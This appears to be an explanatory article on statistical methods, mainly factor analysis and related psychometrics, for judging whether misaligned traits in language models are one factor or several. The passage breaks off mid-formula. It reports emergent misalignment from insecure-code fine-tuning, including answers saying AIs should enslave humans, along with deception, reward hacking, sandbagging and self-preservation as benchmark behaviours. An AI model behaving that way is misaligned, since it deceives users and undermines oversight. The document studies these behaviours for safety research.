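# Statistical methods for deciding whether misaligned traits in language models are one factor or several

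## What it means for misaligned traits to be one factor

Emergent misalignment is a side effect of fine-tuning, the further training that adapts an existing language model to a particular task. It occurs when a model fine-tuned on narrow, flawed data gives deceptive, hostile or dangerous answers to unrelated prompts. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) provides the standard example. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 coding tasks in which every answer contained an undisclosed security vulnerability. The resulting model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave misaligned answers to selected questions unrelated to coding 20% of the time, compared with 0% for the original GPT-4o. Some of these answers asserted that AIs should enslave humans. Copies trained on secure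 code showed nothing similar, and neither did copies trained on the same insecure code where the user had explicitly asked for it. Reward hacking, in which a model exploits loopholes in the scoring of its training tasks, can also produce emergent misalignment.

Betley and colleagues found that the insecure-code models were more willing to deceive, and that they differed markedly from the controls on a benchmark of ethical violations and another of common human falsehoods. Several kinds of bad behaviour had increased together after a single narrow intervention. These behaviours could reflect one underlying trait or several. Psychologists have long asked the same question about intelligence test scores, and they developed factor analysis to study it. The method looks for a small number of unobserved variables that explain the correlations among many scores.

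A trait is a kind of misaligned behaviour with its own score, such as deception or toxicity. A model's profile is its set of trait scores, or of changes in those scores. A factor is an unobserved variable that an analyst posits to explain why several trait scores rise and fall together. A trait is a facet of a broader factor if the factor accounts for most of the trait's reliable variation, meaning the part that would reappear in a second measurement. Suppose fifty models differ in deception. If a general harmfulness factor accounts for nearly all of the reliable variation, deception is a facet, and an analyst can use a model's position on the factor to predict its deception score to within measurement noise. If half of the reliable variation is unrelated to the factor, deception needs its own score, even if it correlates strongly with other traits.

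The number of factors matters first for measurement. Most studies of emergent misalignment report only the share of answers that a judge (a language model that scores another model's responses) rates as misaligned. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) instead measured eight traits, including toxicity, deception, hallucination and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). They fine-tuned eight models on thirteen datasets and found that models with similar overall rates can have very different trait profiles. Wang and colleagues had similarly observed that insecure code and incorrect advice lead to different kinds of misalignment. A single rate would lose little if all the traits reflected one factor, but if they don't, two models with the same rate may need quite different precautions.

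If misaligned traits are one factor, a single fix might also repair all of them. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) describes a GPT-4o model that became misaligned after training on insecure code. Further training on only 120 examples of secure code reduced its rate of misaligned answers to 0%. But the experiment tracked a single overall score, so a trait that its open-ended questions seldom brought out could have survived unnoticed.

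### Correlation, common cause and spillover

People who call misalignment "one factor" may be making any of three claims, and the evidence for each is of a different type.

The weakest meaning of "one factor" is that trait scores correlate across models. Petrova and Burden (2026), in *Pressure Reveals Character*, scored 24 released models on 904 scenarios and found that models that scored high in one category of aligned behaviour tended to score high in the others. They concluded that alignment behaves as a "unified construct", much like general intelligence.

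A stronger claim is that one cause inside the model produces the traits. OpenAI found a candidate in GPT-4o's activations, the numbers the model computes as it processes text. It is a direction that is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding this "misaligned persona" direction to the original model's activations produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it from fine-tuned models' activations reduced misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* (ICLR 2026) reports that different fine-tunes converge on the same linear representation of general misalignment. OpenAI's experiments are better evidence of a common cause than any correlation, because the researchers intervened on the supposed cause itself, but the evidence is incomplete. The intervention almost completely suppressed misalignment after training on insecure code but not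 after training on bad legal information. Either something besides the persona direction contributed to the misalignment in the legal case, or the method was too crude to remove all of the direction's effect (OpenAI likens this kind of steering to a "blunt instrument").

The remaining claim concerns spillover, the change in one trait when someone deliberately induces another. On this claim, if misalignment is one factor, training a model to deceive should also make it more toxic and more sycophantic.

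None of these claims implies the others. Suppose, for example, that careful companies run separate training programmes to reduce sycophancy and toxicity, while careless companies run neither. Scores for the two traits will correlate across the companies' models. But the traits have separate mechanisms inside each model, so training one of the models to be more sycophantic will not change its toxicity.

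If a single internal persona drives both toxicity and flattery, but every model in the comparison has it to the same degree, the scores will not correlate, because a cause that does not vary cannot make them vary together. Changing one score also need not change the other. An engineer who filters insults out of a model's output lowers its toxicity score without changing the persona or the flattery. *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* (van der Maas, Kan and colleagues, 2017) illustrates a common cause with the classic example of thermometers. If you factor-analyse the readings of several mediocre thermometers in different places, the factor will be temperature. But holding a match under one thermometer does not change the readings of the others.

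Spillover can also occur without a common cause. A model trained to agree with its users may agree with an abusive user and join in, so that sycophancy directly raises toxicity. But if all the companies happen to hold sycophancy at the same level, their released models will show no correlation between the two traits.

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, and it may raise the intended trait by strengthening something that many traits share. Betley and colleagues suggest, as one hypothesis about emergent misalignment, that the same internal features drive a variety of harmful behaviours, so teaching a model to write insecure code could promote one such feature and cause broad misalignment. Spillover to other traits after fine-tuning is therefore evidence for a common cause, though it would also occur if one trait directly influenced another. A lack of spillover from an output filter is almost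 no evidence for or against a common cause.

### The rival structures

Suppose that trait scores do correlate. At least four kinds of structure could lie behind the correlations.

The simplest structure has one general factor that affects every trait. A trait's loading is how strongly its score depends on that factor. Other influences on deception, for example, are unrelated to other influences on toxicity. One well-made score then captures most of what the traits have in common, and if the factor is a real cause, a treatment that acts on it should improve all of them.

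The traits might also reflect several correlated factors. For example, toxicity, anti-human sentiment and dangerous advice might belong to a hostility factor, and hallucination and sycophancy to an unreliability factor. Hostile models might also tend to be unreliable, even though the two factors are distinct. A treatment for hostility would then improve the hostility traits more dependably than the unreliability traits. Analysts sometimes explain the correlation between the factors by adding a general factor above them, which affects the traits only through the lower factors.

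A general factor and narrower factors may also both affect the traits directly, which psychologists call a bifactor model. A deception score would then depend partly on general misalignment and partly on something that deception shares only with, for example, sycophancy. This structure can account both for a fix that improves every trait and for language models with the same overall rate of misalignment but different trait profiles. But because a bifactor model is flexible enough to fit many different findings, a good fit is only weak evidence that it is true.

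The structures with no common cause are the least intuitive, and psychologists have worked out two of them in detail. One goes back to Thomson's *A Hierarchy without a General Factor* (1916), a reply to Charles Spearman, who had explained the correlations between mental tests by a single general ability, later known as *g*. Thomson simulated ten tests with 145 dice, and the score on each test was the total of the dice assigned to it. Of the dice, 109 counted towards one test each and 36 towards several, but none counted towards more than five. Two of the tests, for example, used 20 and 21 dice and had five in common, which gives an expected correlation of 0.24. Thomson and his students threw the whole set 36 times, once for each boy in an imaginary class, and the scores met Spearman's own criterion for a general factor. The expected correlations differed by only 0.016 on average from those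 of a set with a real general factor, and Thomson estimated that it would take more than a thousand subjects to tell the two apart.

Thomson's idea grew into a theory that each test draws on a sample of many small, unrelated mental processes, or "bonds". Tests correlate because their samples overlap. The bonds behind misaligned traits might be dispositions such as asserting things without support, disregarding the user's welfare, or imitating crude speech. Deception and hallucination would share the first of these, deception and toxicity would share the second, and no disposition would contribute to every trait.

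Tredoux (2025) argues that Thomson's model of overlapping bonds, closely examined, restates Spearman's ideas about a general factor from a different starting point. *Measuring mental capacity*, a statistical comparison of the two models, finds that they fit data equally well but give radically different accounts of how the brain works. That difference matters more to a developer than the equal fit, because a general factor offers one target for treatment, while overlapping bonds offer many, each affecting only some of the traits. Arthur Jensen and Hans Eysenck objected to the bonds account of intelligence because some very narrow tests load highly on *g*, though a narrow test should sample few bonds. Van der Maas and colleagues (2017) are unsure how robust that finding is. If a very narrow misaligned trait loaded as highly as the broad ones, that would also be hard for the bonds account to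 explain. Thomson claimed only that Spearman's calculations could not settle the matter, and he warned readers against concluding that general ability is a fiction.

The other worked-out alternative is mutualism, which van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues proposed in *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence* (2006). They compare the mind to a lake. Good water, varied plants and varied animals may go together across lakes, and a factor analysis would then find a general factor of lake quality, but biologists can explain the pattern by the effects that parts of an ecosystem have on one another. They simulated 1,000 people with sixteen abilities each. The natural limits of the abilities were independent, so nothing in the simulation corresponded to *g*. When the abilities grew separately, their correlations were close to zero. When each ability slightly boosted the growth of the others, the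 correlations rose to about 0.5, a one-factor model fitted the data well, and all sixteen abilities loaded highly on the factor. A third simulation, with correlated limits, gave nearly the same results. Some simulated people still did well at everything, but for different reasons, such as exceptional limits in memory for one and in language for another.

There is some support for mutualism in children. Kievit, Hofman and Nation (2019), in *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning in Young Children*, followed 227 children aged six to eight and replicated an earlier finding that vocabulary and reasoning promote each other's growth. For language models, mutualism is so far an analogy. Flattery would have to increase fabrication during fine-tuning, and fabrication would have to increase deception. Researchers could look for this by measuring the traits at successive points in training.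 Scores from finished models are much less useful. Van der Maas and colleagues (2017) point out that in the special case where every influence is equally strong, mutualism and a one-factor model with equal loadings predict exactly the same correlations.

A table of positive correlations cannot by itself establish a general cause. *Investigating the Dimensionality of Early Numeracy* quotes Van Bork and colleagues as saying that any such table will support a general factor model, whether or not a general factor exists. *The Thomson Ability-Sampling Model* (2010), a statistician's working note, reaches a similar view of Thomson's case and contrasts what the data alone can show with scientific knowledge of the causal mechanism. Researchers can investigate causes more easily in language models than in schoolchildren, because they can inspect a model's internals, retrain it and measure it again.

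### Which models the correlation compares

A correlation is calculated across a population of units, the things being compared. Petrova and Burden compared released models from nine providers. Domingues and colleagues compared fine-tuned copies, each made by training one starting model on one dataset with one random seed. An analyst could also keep the starting model and dataset fixed and vary only the seed. Or the units could be prompts given to a single model, to test whether the prompts that bring out deceptive answers also bring out hostile ones. Each population has its own sources of variation, and a factor can only summarise variation that is present in the population studied.

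The correlation across all models and the correlation within each starting model can even have opposite signs. Suppose two starting models each have two fine-tuned copies, with invented scores out of 100. One model's first copy scores 10 on deception and 20 on sycophancy, and its second scores 20 and 10. The other model's copies score 60 and 70, and 70 and 60. Across all four copies the correlation is 0.92, so the two traits look like one factor. Within each starting model, however, the copy with more deception has less sycophancy. The positive correlation comes entirely from the gap between the two starting models, which may have existed before fine-tuning. If the starting models scored 5 and 55 on both traits, an analyst who correlates the changes in scores rather than the final scores gets −1 from the same four copies. Domingues and colleagues measure changes for a related reason, to exclude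 misalignment that was already present in the starting model.

The right population of models to compare depends on how the result will be used. A company choosing among released models wants to know whether one score ranks them fairly, and why the traits correlate hardly matters for that. A company worried that a narrow fine-tune will do broad damage needs to compare fine-tuned copies, preferably of the model it intends to use. Neither comparison shows how the traits are produced inside a single model. Van der Maas and colleagues (2017) say that psychologists often confuse differences between people with the structure inside one person: even if one general factor describes the differences between people's test scores, it does not follow that the brain has one general intelligence module.

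## How factor analysis counts factors, and where the count misleads

Factor analysis starts from a table of scores with one row for each model and one column for each trait. The analyst uses this table to compute a correlation matrix, which lists the correlation between each pair of traits. Eight traits, for example, form 28 pairs. To calculate each correlation, the analyst rescales both traits' scores to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, multiplies each model's two scores together, and averages the products.

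Rescaling removes the average level of each trait. If fine-tuning had raised every copy's deception and toxicity scores by an extra 30 points, the matrix would be the same. It records only how traits vary together across models, so an equal rise in all of them doesn't appear in it.

In an invented example, four traits are hostile (toxicity, threats, anti-human sentiment and dangerous advice) and four make a model unreliable (deception, hallucination, sycophancy and carelessness). Traits in the same group correlate at 0.8 and traits in different groups at 0.6. The table has enough models to make sampling error negligible, which is rare in real tables. Two factors generated this correlation matrix, but a reader could easily conclude that misalignment is one factor because every correlation is high.

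### The common factor model

The common factor model with one factor treats each score as a sum:

score = loading × factor + specific part + error

The specific part is reliable variation that belongs to one trait alone. The error is the part that would change if someone measured the same language model again. When scores and factor are both standardised, the square of a loading is the share of the trait's variance that the factor explains. The factor model assumes that specific parts and errors are unrelated across traits, so two traits can correlate only through the factor, and their correlation equals the product of their loadings. For example, loadings of 0.9 and 0.7 imply a correlation of 0.63.

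In the example, all 28 correlations can be reproduced from two numbers. Each trait loads 0.894 on its own group's factor, and the two factors correlate at 0.75. Two hostile traits therefore correlate at 0.894 × 0.894 = 0.8, and a hostile trait and an unreliable one correlate at 0.894 × 0.75 × 0.894 = 0.6.

The hostility factor explains 80% of each trait's variance. The other 20% is a mixture of variance specific to that trait and measurement error, which one round of scoring cannot separate. Separating them matters because whether a trait is a facet depends only on its reliable variation. If a second round showed that toxicity scores were 90% reliable, the factor would account for 0.8 out of 0.9, or 89%, of the reliable variation, and toxicity would be a facet of hostility. Whether toxicity is also a facet of something broader is harder to determine.

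### Eigenvalues and effective dimensionality

Most methods for counting factors use eigenvalues, which here are variances of weighted sums of the eight standardised scores, with weights whose squares add up to 1. The first eigenvalue is the largest variance such a sum can have, and the sum that reaches it is the first principal component. The second eigenvalue is the largest variance possible for a sum uncorrelated with the first component, and so on. Eight traits have eight eigenvalues, which add up to 8.

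The first component in the example weights all traits equally, and its eigenvalue is the sum of any row of the matrix: 1 + 3 × 0.8 + 4 × 0.6 = 5.8. It accounts for 5.8/8, or 72.5%, of the variance. The second component contrasts the hostile traits with the unreliable ones, and its eigenvalue is 1 + 3 × 0.8 − 4 × 0.6 = 1.0. The other six contrast traits within a group, such as toxicity with threats, and each has an eigenvalue of 1 − 0.8 = 0.2.

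Effective dimensionality summarizes the eigenvalues (λ) as one number, (Σλ)²/Σλ². It equals 1 when one component accounts for all the variance and 8 when eight components account for equal shares of it. In the example, it is 64/34.88 = 1.83.

In a second invented set, a single factor lies behind all eight traits. Every trait loads 0.828 on it, so every pair correlates at 0.686, which is also the mean of the 28 correlations in the two-factor set. The first eigenvalue is again 5.8, or 72.5% of the total, and the other seven are 0.31 each. The effective dimensionality is 1.86, slightly higher than that of the two-factor set.

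Effective dimensionality depends only on the number of traits and the average of their squared correlations. Anything that weakens the correlations, including measurement noise, raises it. If one factor produced eight noisy scores that all correlated at 0.3, the effective dimensionality would be 4.9.

Part of the trouble is that a principal component is not a common factor. A component is a weighted sum of the measured scores, including their specific parts and errors, and any table of numbers has components. A common factor is a hypothesized variable that accounts only for what traits share. To look for common factors, an analyst replaces the 1s on the diagonal of the matrix, which represent each trait's whole variance, with the portion the trait shares with others (its communality). In the two-factor set the communality is 0.8, and the eigenvalues become 5.6, 0.8 and six zeros. In the one-factor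 set they become 5.5 and seven zeros. The number of non-zero eigenvalues now equals the number of factors. But analysts don't know the communalities in advance, and in real samples the eigenvalues that should be zero come out as small positive and negative numbers, so the analyst still has to decide how large an eigenvalue must be to count.

### Parallel analysis

An old rule, the Kaiser criterion, keeps every component with an eigenvalue above 1. *Exploratory Graph Analysis for Factor Retention* explains that the rule regularly keeps too many because sampling error pushes some eigenvalues above 1 even when no factor underlies them. In the two-factor set, the second eigenvalue is exactly 1, so the rule would give one factor in some samples and two in others.

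John Horn proposed parallel analysis in 1965 to deal with sampling error. The analyst generates perhaps 100 tables of random numbers, each with as many models and traits as the real table, and calculates their eigenvalues. The analyst then compares each real eigenvalue, starting with the largest, with the random eigenvalues of the same rank, and stops counting factors at the first one that isn't larger. Horn used the mean of the random eigenvalues as the threshold, but many later users prefer the 95th percentile. *Deterministic parallel analysis* (2017) reviews the method's record, which is good. In simulations from 1986, Zwick and Velicer found it consistently accurate, and about 65% of its errors were overestimates.

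Parallel analysis undercounts the factors in the two-factor set. For 100 models and eight traits, the second eigenvalue of random data averages about 1.3, but in the example it is 1.0. The method will therefore usually keep one factor, just as it does for the set that really has one. Collecting more models does not help much, because the random-data average shrinks towards 1 but stays above it.

The comparison is biased against the second factor. In random data the first eigenvalue is modest and leaves plenty of variance for the second, whereas the first component in the example accounts for 5.8 of the 8 units of variance. *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Dimension under Heavy-Tailed and Mixed-Signals* (2026) discusses this "shadowing" of small factors by large ones and describes a remedy by Dobriban and Owen, a "deflated" version of the method that removes each factor found before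 testing for the next. After the first component is removed, the remaining seven eigenvalues in the example average 0.31, so the second eigenvalue of 1.0 stands out clearly.

*Searching for G*, a study of a reasoning test, reports the same weakness: when factors correlate highly, parallel analysis based on components tends to suggest only one. A version based on common factors does better with the example. If each trait's communality is estimated from how well the other seven traits predict it, the second eigenvalue is 0.74, roughly double what random data for 100 models would produce. But this version can mislead when loadings fall below 0.4, and *Exploratory Graph Analysis for Factor Retention* favors the component version because it has often performed better in simulations. For misaligned traits, the serious alternative to one factor is several strongly correlated factors. The component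 version is weakest in that case, so a one-factor result from it is weak evidence.

### Rotation

An analyst who has settled on two factors still has to choose how to describe them. Two factors span a plane, and the axes can point in any direction within it without changing the predicted correlations. Each row of this table reproduces the two-factor matrix exactly.

| Choice of axes | Loadings of each hostile trait | Loadings of each unreliable trait | Correlation between factors |
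|---|---|---|---|
| Unrotated | 0.84 and 0.32 | 0.84 and −0.32 | 0 |
| Varimax, which keeps the factors uncorrelated | 0.82 and 0.37 | 0.37 and 0.82 | 0 |
| Oblique, which lets the factors correlate | 0.89 and 0 | 0 and 0.89 | 0.75 |

In the first row, misalignment has a strong general factor and a minor contrast between hostility and unreliability, while in the last row it has two distinct but related factors. Both descriptions fit the data equally well, so analysts cannot use fit to choose between them. They usually prefer a rotation in which each trait loads on as few factors as possible, an ideal that the psychologist L. L. Thurstone called simple structure in the 1930s. Simple structure makes results easier to read, but the underlying causes may not follow the same pattern.

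When traits are all positively correlated, the first component has positive weights on every one of them. A report that every trait loads on the unrotated first factor is therefore close to worthless as evidence for a single factor.

### Alpha, tetrads and fit indices

Researchers sometimes cite Cronbach's alpha, a measure of the reliability of a total score, as evidence that the items in it measure one thing. For k standardised traits with a mean correlation of r, the formula is

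alpha = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

Alpha depends only on the number of traits and their mean correlation. Both invented sets have eight traits and a mean correlation of 0.686, so alpha is 0.95 for both. If the correlations were 0.8 within the hostility and unreliability groups and 0 between them, alpha would still be 0.81, above the 0.7 that many researchers accept. Alpha also rises as traits are added. With a mean correlation of 0.3, it is 0.56 for three traits and 0.90 for twenty. Merino Soto and Angulo Ramos (2013), in *Parallel analysis and MBI-HSS*, criticize a validation of a burnout questionnaire for calculating one alpha for all the items, although the questionnaire's factors are generally independent.

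A much older check, the tetrad difference, does distinguish the two sets. If one factor explains everything, the correlation between any two traits is the product of their loadings. For toxicity, threats, deception and sycophancy, the toxicity–threats correlation times the deception–sycophancy correlation must then equal the product of all four loadings, and so must the toxicity–deception correlation times the threats–sycophancy correlation. The tetrad difference is the first product minus the second, so it should be zero. It is zero in the one-factor set and 0.8 × 0.8 − 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.28 in the two-factor set.

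But the choice of traits matters. With three hostile traits and one unreliable trait, both products are 0.8 × 0.6, so their difference is zero. The second factor shows up only in groups of four with two traits from each side, which make up 36 of the 70 possible groups. If a study measures seven hostile traits and one unreliable trait, no analysis of its correlations can reveal an unreliability factor, because that factor would look the same as the unreliable trait's specific part.

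If a single factor explains the correlations, the tetrad differences must be zero, but zero tetrad differences do not prove that there is a single cause. Spearman relied on an earlier form of this criterion, and Thomson used dice to generate scores that met it without any general factor.

Factor analysis software tests all the correlations at once and reports how far the model's predictions are from them. RMSEA (root mean square error of approximation) is the square root of the misfit per degree of freedom, after an allowance for sampling error. The degrees of freedom are the number of correlations minus the number of loadings to estimate, so a one-factor model of eight traits has 28 − 8 = 20. CFI (comparative fit index) compares the model's misfit with that of a baseline model in which no traits correlate. By convention, an RMSEA below about 0.05 and a CFI above 0.95 indicate good fit. *Evaluating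 model fit of measurement models in confirmatory factor analysis* (Goretzko et al., 2023) describes another index, SRMR (standardised root mean square residual), which summarises the gaps between observed and predicted correlations.

The best one-factor model for the two-factor set predicts a correlation of 0.686 for every pair, which is 0.114 too low within the groups and 0.086 too high between them. The RMSEA is 0.28, the CFI 0.80 and the SRMR 0.09, so an analyst would reject the model. A model with two correlated factors fits perfectly.

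This result depends on how well each trait is measured. Suppose the two factors still correlate at 0.75, but added noise lowers each loading from 0.89 to 0.55. Traits now correlate at 0.3 within groups and 0.225 between them. For a one-factor model, RMSEA drops to 0.054 and CFI rises to 0.947, which many analysts would accept. The noise has made the wrong model harder to reject, although the factors behind the scores have not changed.

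The fit indices can also conflict. In *Model Fit Is a Fallible Indicator of Model Quality in Quantitative Psychopathology*, Greene, Eaton and colleagues (2022) fit a single-factor model to data from an American survey on alcohol and related conditions. Its RMSEA of 0.049 met the usual cutoff for good fit, but its CFI of 0.871 fell well short.

### Higher-order and bifactor models

Suppose the analyst accepts two factors that correlate at 0.75. In a higher-order model, each would load 0.866 on the general factor, since 0.866² = 0.75. Toxicity's loading on the general factor is its loading on hostility multiplied by hostility's loading on the general factor, or 0.894 × 0.866 = 0.775.

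In a bifactor model, the group factor for hostility represents what the hostile traits share apart from general misalignment. In the example, general loadings of 0.775 and group loadings of 0.447 reproduce the matrix, since 0.775² + 0.447² = 0.8.

With these loadings, the two models are the same model in different notation. A higher-order model requires the ratio of general loading to group loading to be constant within each group (1.73 in the example). *Modeling General and Specific Abilities* explains that a bifactor model lets this ratio vary between traits in the same group, which gives it more freedom to fit the data.

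Either model lets an analyst calculate omega-hierarchical, the share of variance in the total score that comes from the general factor. The analyst adds up the general loadings, squares the sum, and divides by the variance of the total score, which equals the sum of all entries in the correlation matrix. In the example, this gives (8 × 0.775)²/46.4 = 0.83. For two unrelated groups, where alpha was 0.81, omega-hierarchical would be 0. It is better than alpha for deciding whether to reduce a profile to one number, provided the model has the right general factor.

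A lopsided model also reproduces every correlation in the example exactly. In it, the hostile traits load 0.894 on the general factor and have no group factor of their own, while the unreliable traits load 0.671 on the general factor and 0.592 on a group factor. Its omega-hierarchical is 0.84, but its "general factor" is just hostility. In the symmetrical solution, the general factor explains 75% of the variance that toxicity and deception each share with other traits. In the lopsided one, it explains all of the shared variance for toxicity and 56% for deception. The same data therefore make deception look like a fairly clear facet in the first solution and a borderline case in the second.

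More groups of traits would reduce this freedom. With three groups, the three correlations between groups determine how strongly each group depends on the general factor (its loading), but no correlations are left to test whether a single general factor is enough. Four groups have six correlations and only four loadings, so the higher-order model can fail to fit the data.

### Why bifactor models fit so well

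Analysts often compare how well the structures fit, and the bifactor model usually fits best. *The Bifactor Model Fits Better Than the Higher-Order Model in More Than 90% of Comparisons for Mental Abilities Test Batteries* reports that the bifactor model fit better in 164 of 166 statistical comparisons. But Murray and Johnson (2013), in *The limitations of model fit in comparing the bi-factor versus higher-order models*, argued from logic and simulations that the comparison is inherently biased towards the bifactor model.

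Real data always contain small complications that neither model includes, such as two traits whose scores rest on similar prompts. The bifactor model, which is looser, can absorb some of these. Greene and colleagues simulated data from correlated factors in *Are Fit Indices Used to Test Psychopathology Structure Biased?* (2019). Indices that penalise extra parameters tended to favour the correct model when the data had no such complications, but favoured the incorrect bifactor model when they did. In *Why Do Bi-Factor Models Outperform Higher-Order g Factor Models?* (2024), the true model was higher-order, but one older index would have favoured the bifactor model in more than 99% of comparisons.

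A model's fitting propensity is its ability to fit all sorts of data, whether or not the model is correct. Bonifay and Cai (2017), in *On the complexity of item response theory models*, tested it by fitting models to 1,000 random data sets. The bifactor model and an exploratory factor model (which lets every trait load on every factor) tended strongly to fit any data. A one-factor model did not, even though it had one more adjustable parameter. So fitting propensity depended on the arrangement of the parameters as well as their number, but the usual fit indices penalise only the number.

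Defenders of bifactor comparisons dispute this. In *Assessing the fitting propensity of factor models* (2025), Bader and Moshagen fitted common factor structures to three million random matrices and concluded that the number of free parameters accounted for almost all the differences in flexibility. In their view, RMSEA compares a bifactor model fairly with its rivals because it already penalises extra parameters. In a separate exchange with Greene and colleagues, they added that the indices had correctly favoured the bifactor model, because it was closer to the simulated data.

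Bonifay, Cai and colleagues, in *Reassessing the fitting propensity of factor models*, reply that Bader and Moshagen never compared models with equal numbers of parameters, so they could not isolate the effect of how the parameters are arranged. They also object that the study used only positive correlations and discarded up to 78% of cases because at least one model failed to converge. Their own test used 10,000 random correlation matrices of 16 variables. Three bifactor models, each with 48 parameters but with three, four and five group factors, met the same standard of fit on 41.7%, 35.0% and 29.6% of the matrices, respectively.

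This shows that arrangement matters, but it counts against bifactor models less than it may seem to. An exploratory two-factor model was more flexible than a bifactor model with the same number of parameters (43.5% against 31.4%), and five correlated factors and a variant of the bifactor model were about equally flexible. Bader and Moshagen were also not clearly wrong to use only positive correlations. If misaligned traits nearly always correlate positively, a model's ability to fit odd patterns of negative correlations matters little to someone studying those traits.

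The two camps disagree more about principle than about arithmetic. Bader and Moshagen are right that a fit index measures how close a model is to the data and can do so accurately. Greene and colleagues argue that a model can fit the data closely without recovering the structure that produced them, and this is the point that matters for the trait-or-facet question. *On the Distortion of Model Fit* argues that this kind of distortion should be expected in other model comparisons too, so the dispute seems less specific to bifactor models.

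A more demanding check is whether the general factor stays nearly the same when the set of traits changes slightly. Greene and colleagues report that Watts and colleagues tried this with bifactor models of psychiatric symptoms, dropping one of 15 indicators at a time and comparing the resulting general factors. A truly general factor should hardly have changed, but the correlations between versions ranged from −0.9 to 0.9. Anyone who claims a general factor of misalignment could run the same check in an afternoon.

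### The dark core of human personality

Human personality research has its own version of the dispute about misaligned traits. In 2018 the psychologists Morten Moshagen, Benjamin Hilbig and Ingo Zettler proposed that psychopathy, narcissism, Machiavellianism, sadism, spitefulness and other malevolent traits share a common core, which they called the Dark Factor of Personality, or D. It is a tendency to pursue one's own ends at other people's expense, along with beliefs that justify doing so. The traits differ in how the tendency shows itself. A psychopathic person may hardly notice the harm, a Machiavellian person may notice and not care, and a sadistic person may enjoy it. Early support for D came from bifactor models of nine such traits, so it is open to the objections above. (Moshagen is also the co-author of the defence of bifactor comparisons.)

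D's proponents describe it as what all the narrower traits have in common, but they hold that some of those traits also carry further meaning of their own, to different extents (*On the (number of) aversive traits it takes to approximate the common core of aversive personality*, 2023). To study that remainder in, say, narcissism, a researcher has to measure D and subtract it. Many studies try to do this with three or four dark traits. The 2023 study examined about 63,000 combinations of traits to find out how many, and which ones, approximate D closely. If the set is too small, the estimate of D also reflects the peculiarities of the traits in it, and subtracting that estimate misrepresents what is left.

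Some critics accept that there is a common core but deny that it is new. Personality psychologists already had a broad dimension called Agreeableness, whose opposite pole, antagonism, largely overlaps with this core. When the critics measured both thoroughly, D and Agreeableness correlated at −0.90 after correction for measurement error, and their relations to other traits were almost exactly opposite. D's proponents had argued that existing definitions of Agreeableness were too broad, and the critics answered that earlier comparisons had measured it too narrowly. A correlation of −0.90 leaves 19% of the variance unshared. Whether that justifies a separate construct is the trait-or-facet question again, one level higher in the trait hierarchy.

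The name is also disputed. *Psychologists urge an end to labeling antisocial traits as dark* (VCU News, 2025) reports on an article by David Chester, Donald Lynam and Joshua Miller, who want their field to drop the word "dark" as stigmatising, sensational and imprecise. The charge of imprecision is the one that matters for language models, because factor analysis produces only loadings and the analyst chooses the name. A factor that raises every misaligned trait score might deserve the name "misalignment", or it might be something already familiar, such as incoherence or a readiness to go along with the user. Critics of D could make their case because someone had measured Agreeableness in the same people. A study of language models would likewise need to score the obvious alternative explanations alongside the traits.

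## Factor analyses that compare released models

Published factor analyses of released models disagree about the number of factors. One finds a single general factor of alignment, and another finds three. Even for refusal alone, one study finds a single dimension and another rejects that model. The studies scored different things, and some of their tests were too weak to distinguish one factor from several strongly correlated ones.

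### One factor across 24 models

Petrova and Burden make the broadest case for a general factor. They use 904 scenarios, which are conversations that put a model under pressure. In one, a user cites past startup success to get help polishing a pitch for a business that loses $90 on every customer. The scenarios cover 37 behaviours in six categories: honesty, safety, non-manipulation, robustness to attack, corrigibility (accepting human correction and control) and scheming. Claude Opus 4.5 judged every response on a scale from 1 to 5, where 5 is always the most desirable.

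The principal component analysis used a table of 24 models by 37 behaviours, after 27 scenarios on which all models scored the same were dropped. Of the 666 pairs of behaviours, 95.3% correlated positively, and the mean correlation was 0.54. The first component accounted for 60.2% of the variance and the second for 7.8%. In parallel analysis, only the first eigenvalue, 22.28, exceeded the random-data threshold of 5.34.

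Most of these figures, and the reported Cronbach's alpha of 0.978, restate the mean correlation, although the authors present them as several indicators that converge on one factor. For 37 behaviours with a mean correlation of 0.54, alpha is 37 × 0.54 / (1 + 36 × 0.54) = 0.978, the reported value, so it adds no information beyond that mean. The size of the first component is hardly independent evidence either, because it would account for 55% of the variance if every pair correlated at exactly 0.54.

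Parallel analysis shows that the correlations are far too strong to be noise, but it is a poor test for a second factor here. The first component takes 22.3 of the 37 units of variance, which leaves less for the second, whose eigenvalue is about 2.9. Petrova and Burden do not report a deflated test, which would correct for this by removing the first component before testing the second. They acknowledge that 24 models are too few for 37 behaviours and that the factor structure may not be stable.

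The loadings also suggest a narrower factor than "alignment". A model's position on it mostly reflects how readily the model deceives and manipulates people. The highest loadings are for strategic deception and preference falsification (0.963 each), deception (0.955) and manipulation resistance (0.954). Some of these behaviours are close to duplicates, since deception, strategic deception and manipulation resistance correlate with one another at about 0.93. The average loading is 0.91 for the non-manipulation category but only 0.57 for robustness and 0.55 for corrigibility. Accepting valid corrections, for example, has a loading of 0.47, so the factor explains 22% of its variance.

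Some of the low loadings may only mean that the test was too easy. Sandbagging (deliberate underperformance) has a loading of 0.23, but the average score on it was 4.83 out of 5, which leaves little variation for a factor to explain. We cannot tell from these data whether sandbagging is a separate trait or a facet of a broader one.

Self-preservation is the only behaviour with a negative loading, at −0.113. With 24 models, a loading this small is indistinguishable from zero, so the cautious reading is that self-preservation had no detectable relation to the general factor. Petrova and Burden take the negative loading to mean that models high on the factor are less self-preserving. But under their rubric, a model scores 5 if it supports human oversight, for instance by wanting to keep its kill switch, so a negative loading would mean that models high on the factor are slightly more self-preserving.

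### Three factors across 134 models

*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) analyses eight existing benchmarks rather than new scenarios. Most of the benchmarks test whether a model refuses harmful requests. OR-Bench-Hard tests for over-refusal by rewarding answers to harmless requests that look dangerous. TruthfulQA rewards truthful answers to questions that invite common falsehoods.

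Item response theory describes the response to each test item (here, a benchmark prompt) rather than a total score. In the two-parameter model, the probability that a language model gives the rewarded response is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

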